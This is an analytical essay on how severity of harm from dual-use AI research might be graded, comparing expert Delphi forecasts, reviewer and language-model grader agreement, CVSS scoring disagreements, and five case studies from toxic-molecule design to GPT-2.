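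The best reply is to include the losses from delay in the same calculation. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information from waiting is worth. In the worked example, delay loses 10 units nine times out of ten, or 9 on average, while the information avoids a net loss of 130 one time in ten, or 13 on average. Waiting is therefore better by 4 units on average. If the first year of publication were worth 20 units because hospitals needed the defence at once, publishing now would be better, yielding 15 units on average against 9 for waiting.

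Competition also changes the answer. If another team is certain to publish the same result at the end of the year, waiting yields −5 on average, because the public loses the first year's benefit and still bears the risk. With the original figures, authors should wait only if they think the chance of another team publishing by then is below about 29%.

The calculation leaves out who bears the burden of waiting. Sunstein warned that the burden of keeping a choice open may fall on the people least able to bear it. Patients with resistant infections would suffer most of the harm from delaying the antibiotic paper, while the people the delay protected from a toxin might live elsewhere. A reviewer should at least know who falls into each group before choosing to wait.

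Much of what is lost by waiting also depends on how long the answer takes. If the authors could learn in one month whether the misuse was real, waiting would yield about 17 units instead of 9. In a case about environmental impact statements, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, observed that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it is built, so a late study may change nothing. Authors who have announced a release date are probably just as reluctant to change course. If reviewers could settle the question during the last month of experiments, before there was anything to publish, nothing would be lost by waiting.

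## Whether people and models agree when they grade harm

A severity scale helps a conference only if two reviewers who read the same paper choose roughly the same level. Otherwise a paper's grade depends on who reviews it. Researchers have compared graders on several related tasks, including forecasting the harm AI will do and scoring software flaws, and the graders often disagreed.

### What 272 experts expected

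Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm 24 risks from AI would do over the next five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method. The experts answered in September 2025, then read each other's anonymous answers and reasons in October and November and could revise their own each time. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

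The experts graded harm on five levels, with a description of each level for ten kinds of harm. Four of the ten, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
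| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse |

The other six kinds of harm are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of human and civil rights. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, a research group that helped run the study.

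For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over the five severity levels. Twenty points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of a catastrophe. The mean severity is the average of the level numbers, weighted by those points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert who gives the levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points has a mean severity of 2.55.

Five risks came out on top, on the assumption that governments and companies take no new measures against them:

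| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead. On the same assumption, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they instead assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the mean severity of each risk fell by about half a level or less, and they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

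### Why the top five are so close

A gap of 0.05 between first and fifth place could mean that the experts found these risks almost equally bad, but mean levels can also be close when the expected harms are very different. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on level 3, and another puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. Both have a mean of 3, but if the harm is deaths, the first expert expects fewer than a hundred and the second expects at least 500,000.

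Similarly, in the results, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean, but their chances of catastrophe differ by 4.9 percentage points. If every catastrophe killed a million people, that difference would amount to 49,000 expected deaths.

Grading each risk by its highest level in any of ten columns probably also pushed the means closer together. A loss of $1 million anywhere in the world within five years is enough for "substantial", so few global risks can stay on the bottom two levels. One expert pointed out that 200 graphic designers losing a year's work would exceed that sum, even if the rest of society benefited from the technology.

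Averages also hide disagreement between experts. If all 84 experts who listed weapons and cyberattacks among their fields rated that risk, the width of its confidence interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. Answers would be about that spread out if, for example, four-fifths of the experts put the chance of catastrophe near 6% and the rest put it near 80%, in which case nobody's answer would be close to the average of 21%. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts differed most over how many points to put on the extreme levels.

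A different group of experts also rated each risk. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and specialists may worry most about their own subject.

### Levels that experts read differently

Saeri and colleagues warn that the harms described at a given level may not be equally bad. For example, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths listed at its level. They add that small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across the 10% mark.

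In a trial with six experts, Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm at $10 billion, which losses from cybercrime already exceed every year. They then raised it to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels. One expert asked in a comment how to grade such a loss.

Another expert wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year". The rubric doesn't contain that figure, which is $100 billion divided by five years. The expert had apparently added up all the scams in the period. Someone who agreed about every scam but took a catastrophe to mean a single enormous theft could have called one very unlikely, a grade at the opposite end of the scale.

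Choosing what to compare the harm with raised a similar problem. One expert described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or only the deaths beyond those expected with the most likely alternative, an expensive blood test that many of the same patients might never get.

The experts' own priorities did not always match their severity grades. Saeri and colleagues let every expert pick up to three of the 24 risks as most worrying. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth by severity. One expert chose it because dependence grows unnoticed and is very hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. The rubric barely covers that concern, because it separates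 reversible from irreversible damage only for the environment, although "lock-in" at the top of the democracy column also implies permanence. Another, simpler reason for the mismatch may be that experts graded only risks in their own fields but could pick any risk as a worry.

A reviewer who used this rubric for papers would grade the gas attack in the railway station as "severe" because it kills more than 99 people. The exposure of two million psychiatric records would get the same grade, and so would an attack that killed 900,000 people. The hospital attack and the phone fraud would both be "substantial". Wide levels make agreement easier partly because they group very different harms together. Reviewers could therefore agree on every grade and still not know which paper to send to a specialist first.

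### A language model as the grader

People grade harms slowly, so some researchers use language models instead. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses one to read reports from the AI Incident Database and grade each incident, from negligible to catastrophic, on 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out).

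The tracker's makers say it does not capture diffuse harms such as lost jobs, because it grades one incident at a time. Such harms are also less likely to reach the database, since databases built from news reports favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version of the tracker with 1,498 incidents, of which 567 involve malicious actors and only 24 involve socioeconomic or environmental harm. Yet two of the Delphi experts' five most severe risks, competitive dynamics and power centralization, belong to the socioeconomic and environmental category.

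Even when a diffuse harm reaches the database, the number of entries is a poor measure of its breadth. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Some described large numbers of users at once, so the estimated number of conversations was between 10,014 and 110,025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) leaves open how to count the harm from one model when it reaches many people or comes from many separate deployments.

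The tracker's makers also tested the grading in a small pilot, which they describe in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two people with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and separately graded each one on ten kinds of harm, which produced 100 pairs of grades. The team measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which equals 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. The penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance between the grades, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3.

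The two people's grades had a kappa of 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". They may have agreed on more than 31% of the grades, because kappa gives little credit for agreement that chance would also produce. Most incidents do only a few kinds of harm, so both people may have written "negligible" many times. Still, 0.31 is low for two people with the same instructions and the same reports.

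Several of the eight language models matched or beat that figure without any change to their instructions. But the comparison favours the models, because the team compared the two people with each other and compared each model with the grades those people settled on after discussion. Agreed grades probably contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt, which makes them easier to match. The tracker's makers are right that the model agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but this is a low standard.

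A model's answers can also vary from one run to the next. The team ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94% of the time, on average across severity and four other classification tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its answers only 69% of the time, although it was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human score on severity. High repeatability doesn't prove accuracy, since a model could overrate every privacy harm by one level on every run.

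A conference could reasonably use a model as an extra grader and have a person recheck any paper where the model's grade and the human grader's differ by two levels or more. But it shouldn't expect the pilot's results to apply to papers, because graders have to imagine how a paper could be misused, whereas incident reports describe harm that has already happened.

### The common origin of the two rubrics

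The Delphi rubric and the tracker's scale take their kinds of harm from the AI Harm Framework of CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CSET divides harm into tangible, which people can observe and verify, and intangible, which they cannot observe directly. Injuries and stolen money are tangible, while violations of privacy or democratic norms are intangible. The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.

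CSET left severity and spread for future versions, so other people had to supply the levels. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker's grading tool, based its severity scale on CSET's categories, as he explained on the AI Incident Database blog. Saeri and colleagues then drew on both CSET and Mylius for the Delphi study. Because the two rubrics aren't independent, agreement between them is weaker evidence that a grade is right. If Mylius set a level too low, for example, the Delphi rubric could repeat the mistake.

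CSET expects data on tangible harm to be more consistent, because people can check it. Two reviewers should therefore agree more easily about the gas attack than about the exposed diagnoses. A conference that trusted only grades with high agreement would give privacy papers less attention for a reason unrelated to how badly they could hurt people.

### Security professionals who changed their minds

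People have had much more practice scoring software flaws with CVSS than grading harms that AI research could enable, but they still disagree. In an earlier survey, 38% of participants' ratings fell in a different severity band from the one in the main US database of software flaws.

To find the causes of inconsistent scoring, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 professional users of CVSS version 3.1 to score four flaws each. One question, called Scope, was whether an attack could affect anything beyond the component with the flaw. For every flaw used to test this question, about 60% said no and 40% said yes, and statistical agreement was close to zero. One participant said that asking ten people would produce "10 coin tosses". The organisation behind CVSS dropped Scope in version 4.0.

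Participants also judged whether the victim has to do something for the attack to work. In one of the flaws, malicious code sits on a web page and runs whenever somebody visits. Fifty-eight percent said the victim has to act, since visiting the page is an action. This matches the official documentation, but about 30% of the participants had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. About 43% of the 118 repeated ratings changed. These figures probably overstate how inconsistently people score ordinary flaws, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose contentious cases. But nothing about the flaws had changed in between, so new evidence can't explain the different scores.

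Participants' years of experience made no difference to their accuracy, although an earlier study had found that experience did. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to "low". A reviewer could do the same with any rubric by first deciding how harmful a paper seems and then choosing levels to match.

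Most participants knew that CVSS was inconsistent and still found it useful, partly because it gave them a shared way to talk about severity.

### Words, facts and values

Better documentation can't remove every disagreement. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021). In all eight, perceived severity grew roughly exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so a scale with equal steps from 1 to 5 would understate the distance between the top levels. But people in different countries disagreed significantly about which content was worse. This may partly reflect different experience of what such content leads to, but some of it surely reflects what people care about.

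Unclear wording is the easiest problem to fix. The expert who divided $100 billion by five misunderstood the rubric, not scams or the value of money, and one more sentence in it would have prevented the confusion. A conference should state whether reviewers add up separate incidents, over what period, and against what baseline. The MIT team's models did badly at sorting incidents into the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act until the team clarified the instructions, after which Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human score. The team wrote and tested those clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

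Reviewers who disagree about facts need evidence, which more discussion may not supply. If one reviewer expects a toxin model to enable three deaths and another expects 3,000, the editor should find out which step in the attack they disagree about and ask someone who can test it. Sometimes nobody can test it. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A reviewer could likewise write "unknown" next to the range, which would give the editor more information than a confident rating of "substantial" from the middle of the range.

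Reviewers who define terms the same way and agree on the facts can still disagree about values. A survey of former dissidents, for example, can't establish how many deaths are as bad as permanent authoritarian rule. Averaging a 2 and a 5 would hide the disagreement behind a 3.5, which neither reviewer believes is right. The conference has to choose a policy for weighing such harms, publish it and apply it to every paper, or send a paper to full review whenever either reviewer's grade would require it.

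To measure how much reviewers disagree with each other and how much their own grades change over time, a conference could have two reviewers separately grade the same fifty papers, then grade them again some months later. CSET already has two annotators classify each incident independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

A single dispute can involve all of these problems, so it helps to take them in order. Suppose one reviewer gives the paper on matching psychiatric records a 4 and another gives it a 2. The editor first asks what they counted and learns that the second reviewer counted only patients who lost their jobs. Once both count everyone whose diagnosis becomes known, the second reviewer raises the grade to 3. The reviewers then disagree about how many employers would buy the data, and a privacy lawyer can help with that. If they are still one level apart afterwards,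 they may disagree about whether a stranger knowing a patient's diagnosis harms the patient if the patient never finds out, and another expert on data brokers won't settle that question.

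## Five AI results graded on the competing scales

Real results are harder to grade than invented ones because nobody knows in advance what a criminal or a government would do with them. The five results include one from each harm class. The fifth is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, whose effects have had more than seven years to appear. A severity grade depends on the assumed misuse, so each result has one misuse scenario, which is used for every scale.

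### Toxic molecules from a drug model

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues reported that a model for designing medicines could also design poisons. They had been preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. The model normally avoids toxic molecules, but the team had it look for them instead. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of them, including known chemical weapons and new structures it predicted would be more toxic, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design.

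Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. According to the review, the team showed how easily someone can redirect a drug model, and that ease is the hazard whether or not the particular structures would work. An attacker would still have to make a compound, survive handling it and find a way to spread it.

The team published the result as a warning and withheld the operational detail. Withholding the detail probably kept the work from helping people with little skill. It did less to stop a capable group with its own drug model, because the warning contains the idea.

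In this scenario, an attacker uses such a model to prepare the railway station gas attack, which kills 300 people and injures 1,000.

### One attack on encryption published, others withheld

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard mathematical problems about regular grids of points. It is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the US agency NIST that companies are adopting because they should withstand future quantum computers. The most prominent result is a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice those standards use. Anthropic had shared its results two weeks earlier with several outside cryptographers, who gave their verdict in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

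The attack is far too slow to use. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard. Older attacks need much less work but are also impractical. The new attack matters because, as the blocks that make up this type of encryption scheme get larger, the work it needs grows more slowly than the work older attacks need. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep every block at size 256 and become more secure by adding blocks, so the improvement mostly doesn't apply to them.

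CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it is not yet clear whether that will make the real standards easier to break. CIRG still recommended moving to those standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the agency said the attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

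Two days after NIST's statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced different findings. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Before the announcement, they told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics. They nevertheless moved up the deadline for switching their own systems to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

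The British agency had already confirmed part of this. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and called it "the domain of national security". The agency kept its timetable, which has the highest-priority systems switching by the end of 2030, but warned organisations not to treat the dates as optional.

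Anthropic published one attack and withheld the other because they differ in how likely they are to cause harm, not in how severe that harm would be. If somebody turned either into a practical way of reading private messages, the people exposed would suffer the same harm. Publishing the lattice attack adds almost nothing to the chance of misuse in the near future, and it gives defenders time to look for improvements. Publishing the withheld methods could help every foreign intelligence agency that lacks them, while banks and hospitals still run the affected algorithms.

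Defences also matter, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* distinguishes whether a fix exists from how hard it is to spread. Here the fix exists, but millions of organisations have to install it, whereas a software company can send out an ordinary patch in weeks.

But secrecy may not last long. Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third group could too. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST named no affected algorithms and that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, so engineers had to work from rumours. A rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Cryptocurrency prices plunged that week, and one US official told people they didn't need to hoard food, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *AI labs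 confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address*.

Even a perfect migration would leave some people exposed, because new encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The exposure is smaller where services switched early. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

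In the scenario for both results, a government breaks the encryption on messages it has stored from five million people, reads them and jails 400 of the writers for several years.

### A voice-cloning system that Microsoft kept

In June 2024, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E 2, a model that imitates a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. On two standard collections of recordings, they found its output as natural and as close to the original speaker as real speech, which they called human parity. They warned that someone could misuse it to impersonate a speaker or fool a voice identification system. Microsoft published the paper and sample recordings but withheld the model, saying it had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access.

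OpenAI had made a similar choice three months earlier with Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds of speech to clone a voice. It gave the system to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities. Banks that followed this advice could protect customers from any cloning system, including those of less cautious companies.

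The two decisions left different people with access. Other speech laboratories could learn from Microsoft's paper, but a phone-scam gang could do little with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply a piece of research but not to discover it themselves. For a paper without code, that zone contains competent engineers, but working software would have extended it to almost anyone with a laptop.

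Voice fraud did not depend on either system. In 2019 criminals imitated a German executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them €220,000, according to the company's insurer. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no effective technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. The FBI's 2025 figures for complaints involving AI cover many techniques besides voice cloning. They are consistent with a growing problem but cannot show how much worse it would have been if Microsoft had released its model.

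Withholding VALL-E 2 therefore probably prevented little fraud. The decision was still sensible, because the public lost little by it and researchers could read the paper. But a reviewer who counted all voice fraud as harm that VALL-E 2 could have added would greatly overstate the effect of releasing it.

*Scenario:* criminals use the system for the phone fraud that takes €400 from each of 200,000 pensioners.

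### Finding the people behind pseudonyms

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can identify people who write online under pseudonyms. Starting from only their profiles and conversations, a system with internet access identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and participants in interviews with an Anthropic AI tool. A dedicated human investigator would need hours to do the same.

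Earlier methods of identifying anonymous people needed structured data, such as the film ratings used in a well-known study of Netflix customers, but the new method works on ordinary writing from any site. The researchers also tested it on pairs of accounts whose correct match they already knew. In one test, they split a single Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part and had the system match the two, so they could check the answer without learning the user's name.

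Lermen and colleagues concluded that the "practical obscurity" protecting people who use pseudonyms no longer holds. By this they mean that a determined person could often have identified a writer before, but seldom had reason to spend the time. The result adds little to the severity of the harm to any one exposed dissident, but it adds breadth, because a government that could once investigate fifty critics could now investigate fifty thousand.

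There is a good case for the team's decision to publish its paper openly, since people deciding what to post need to know that a false name protects them less than it used to. Withholding the code would offer only limited protection, because anyone can try to build the rest around a general-purpose language model. The warning comes too late for old posts, though, because even a dissident who stops writing cannot recall copies of what is already public.

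*Scenario:* a government uses the method to find and jail the eleven dissidents who wrote anonymous posts.

### GPT-2 and the fear of endless fake text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue text in a plausible style, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It then released larger versions in stages, calling this an experiment in responsible disclosure, and published the full model in November.

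*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes the resulting dispute. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding part of a model back was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a model at once, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they justified openness, because researchers needed the tools to build defences. A group at the University of Washington went further and built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, so that others could learn to detect it.

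These critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch, but no patch can stop readers from believing a false story. Still, the students' copy showed that OpenAI could delay access by months at most.

In 2019, someone might have feared that a group would use the model to write fake news that misled five million voters shortly before an election.

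### The five grades

The grades below are the author's own, not those of the people who produced the results or the scales. The threshold column applies the casualty and money figures in SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, without their conditions about AI models. The human-rights test adds the gravity and breadth parts of the Turing score, leaving out likelihood, for a maximum of 6. The common scale is the Harm Severity Levels.

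| Result and scenario | Catastrophe threshold | Human-rights test | Common scale | Specialist scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic molecules:** 300 killed, 1,000 injured | Over SB 53's, under OpenAI's | 4.5; irreversible for the dead | Level 2 | No levels that fit |
| **Encryption weaknesses:** 5 million people's messages read, 400 writers jailed | Under both | 4.5; irreversible | Level 1 | High (CVSS) |
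| **VALL-E 2:** 200,000 pensioners lose €400 each | Under both | 3.5; reversible where banks refund | Level 1 | Large by victims, small by money |
| **Identifying anonymous users:** 11 dissidents jailed | Under both | 4.5; irreversible | Below level 1 | Very high (ENISA) |
| **GPT-2:** 5 million voters misled | Under both | 4; partly reversible | Below level 1 | None |

An editor with only one specialist available would have them review the toxic-molecule paper if using either the threshold or the common scale. Under the human-rights test, three of the five papers are tied, so the grades alone don't determine which to review.

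### Why the grades differ

**Toxic molecules.** The number of casualties meets the threshold in California's law but not the one in OpenAI's framework. The human-rights score is the same as for the eleven dissidents because death and loss of liberty both score 4 for gravity, and any number of victims up to 10,000 adds the same half point for breadth. The common scale does distinguish three hundred deaths from eleven.

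The specialist grade is missing for a different reason. The US policy on dangerous research lists outcomes for biological agents, so it does not cover a poison. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, but a newly designed molecule may not be on any of them. It would help to ask a chemist how toxic the molecules are and how hard they would be to make, but neither system has a rule for converting the answers into a level of severity.

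**Encryption weaknesses.** The scales disagree on this result mostly because they measure harm in different units. The thresholds count only deaths and property losses, so they leave out imprisonment. On the common scale, 400 people in prison count only as 400 people out of work for a year or more, just above the minimum of 300 for level 1. The scale has no column for the five million people whose messages a stranger has read. If a reviewer priced that exposure at $40 a person, the total of $200 million would reach level 2.

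CVSS recognises lost secrecy. A weakness that let an outsider read protected data, but took unusual effort to exploit, would score about 8 out of 10. CVSS grades the weakness in the system, not what a government does afterwards, so the score doesn't reflect the 400 prisoners or the fact that nobody can protect messages already copied. Of the four scales, only the human-rights test counts this permanence. OpenAI's criteria mention irremediable harm, but they also require the harm to be large enough in deaths or dollars.

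**VALL-E 2.** The fraud gets a fairly low grade under three views, because the total is fairly small and each victim's loss is usually temporary. The number of victims equals 44% of the online fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025, but the money equals only about 0.5% of the reported losses, so the grade for breadth depends on which figure is used. Someone who thinks the betrayal of a pensioner's trust matters more than the €400 would give more weight to the number of victims.

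The views also differ on reversibility. If banks refused refunds, only the human-rights grade would get worse, because the threshold and the common scale are based on what the thieves take, whether or not banks refund it.

**Identifying anonymous users.** The views differ most on this result. Imprisoning eleven dissidents falls below the first level of the common scale, which starts at one death or 300 people out of work, because the thresholds don't cover prison or exposure. But the human-rights test gives the harm the same score as the gas attack, because each dissident loses their liberty and cannot get the years back.

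ENISA's formula also gives a high grade, but calculates it differently. Political opinions score 4 for context. A successful match makes identification certain, so the 4 is not reduced, and the government's intent adds half a point. The total is at least 4.5, which is "very high", and it would be the same for eleven thousand dissidents. The grades differ partly because two scales use units that cannot count lost liberty, and partly because the other two give a high grade even when there are few victims.

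I trust the human-rights grade most here. An editor using the common scale would treat the paper as less dangerous than a $10 million theft, which seems plainly wrong.

**GPT-2.** Misleading five million voters kills no one and takes no one's money, and the voters may never know they were deceived. The common scale would record the harm only if it caused protests large enough to disrupt the economy. There is no specialist scale for it, because manipulation falls outside the four harm classes.

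The human-rights score of 4 combines 2 for gravity, because the harm damages information that people rely on, and 2 for breadth, because it has more than a million victims. Whether voters recover depends on when they learn the truth. A correction a week before the vote could undo much of the harm, but the result would stand if the correction came a week after.

### Milder scenarios

Some of these grades depend heavily on the scenario. If the gas attack killed ten people and seriously injured thirty, it would fall below SB 53's threshold and drop to level 1 on the common scale, but its human-rights score would stay at 4.5.

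If the government read the five million people's messages but jailed nobody, a reviewer might grade the exposure as serious but temporary. The human-rights score would then fall from 4.5 to 4, and there would be nothing left to count on the common scale unless the reviewer put a value on the lost secrecy. The CVSS score would not change. A reviewer could also grade only what the published lattice attack can do now. The grade would then be no harm under every view, because no realistic computer could carry out the attack. The withheld weaknesses might still get a high grade under that rule, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what they are.

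If the phone gang reached 20,000 pensioners instead of 200,000, it would take about $9 million, just under the minimum for level 1, and its human-rights score would fall to 3. If the eleven dissidents lost their jobs instead of their freedom, their human-rights score would drop from 4.5 to 3.5. ENISA's formula would still give "very high", because it grades the data and how easily someone can identify the people in it.

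A mild misuse of GPT-2 might be posting a thousand fake comments on a government website, where a few officials read them. That would score at most 2.5 on the human-rights test and nothing on the common scale.

The two specialist scores change little with the scenario, so reviewers who disagree about the scenario can still reach similar scores. But this also means that the scores are nearly the same whether a government embarrasses its critics or jails them. Changing the scenario moves only one of the five results across the catastrophe threshold, because the other four were already below it.

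### Feared harm and observed harm

GPT-2 has the longest record. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had already demonstrated one of the feared uses on a small scale. In October 2019 he used GPT-2 to write about a thousand fake comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling them from real comments. Weiss then withdrew them.

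The larger harms, if they occurred, came later and through stronger models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that were using its newer models, and that the models did not seem to have meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. Besides writing text, a campaign has to get people to see its posts and believe them.

So the 2019 forecast was partly right about the field but mostly wrong about GPT-2. OpenAI had identified real misuses, but the model was too weak to make them common, and other developers would soon have had something similar anyway. This verdict needs some caution because a successful fake review looks like a real one, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that diffuse harms didn't happen than it would be for a gas attack.

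The shorter records of the other results are mixed:

| Result | Harm feared | Harm observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules | New chemical weapons | No attack publicly traced to the work |
| Published lattice attack | A break of the new encryption standards | None, and no practical attack |
| Withheld weaknesses | Adversaries reading protected data | No misuse reported; market losses and pressure for a costly migration |
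| VALL-E 2 | Impersonation and fooled voice checks | Voice fraud with other tools |
| Identifying anonymous users | Exposure of people who rely on pseudonyms | Too early to tell |

The withheld weaknesses are unusual because the first visible harm came from the warnings, not from an attack. That does not make the warnings a mistake, since they let organisations start replacing the affected systems. But a hazard review that considered only misuse would have missed this harm. Harm to the anonymous users may go unrecorded even if it occurs, because a dissident whom the police track down is unlikely to learn which method they used.

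None of these records shows that a severity grade was too high. The grade for toxic molecules describes what would happen to passengers if an attacker used them, and four years without an attack don't make such an attack less deadly. The lack of attacks is evidence about likelihood, but not very strong evidence when events are rare. If the chance of an attack were 5% each year, there would still be about an 81% chance of seeing none in four years.

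Observed harm is more useful for correcting a severity grade when someone has measured it. Fraud is the best candidate here for such a correction. Investigators could compare how much victims of voice-cloning fraud lost, how many recovered their money and how long the others stayed in debt. A reviewer could then replace the assumed €400 loss with actual losses, including those that victims never recovered.
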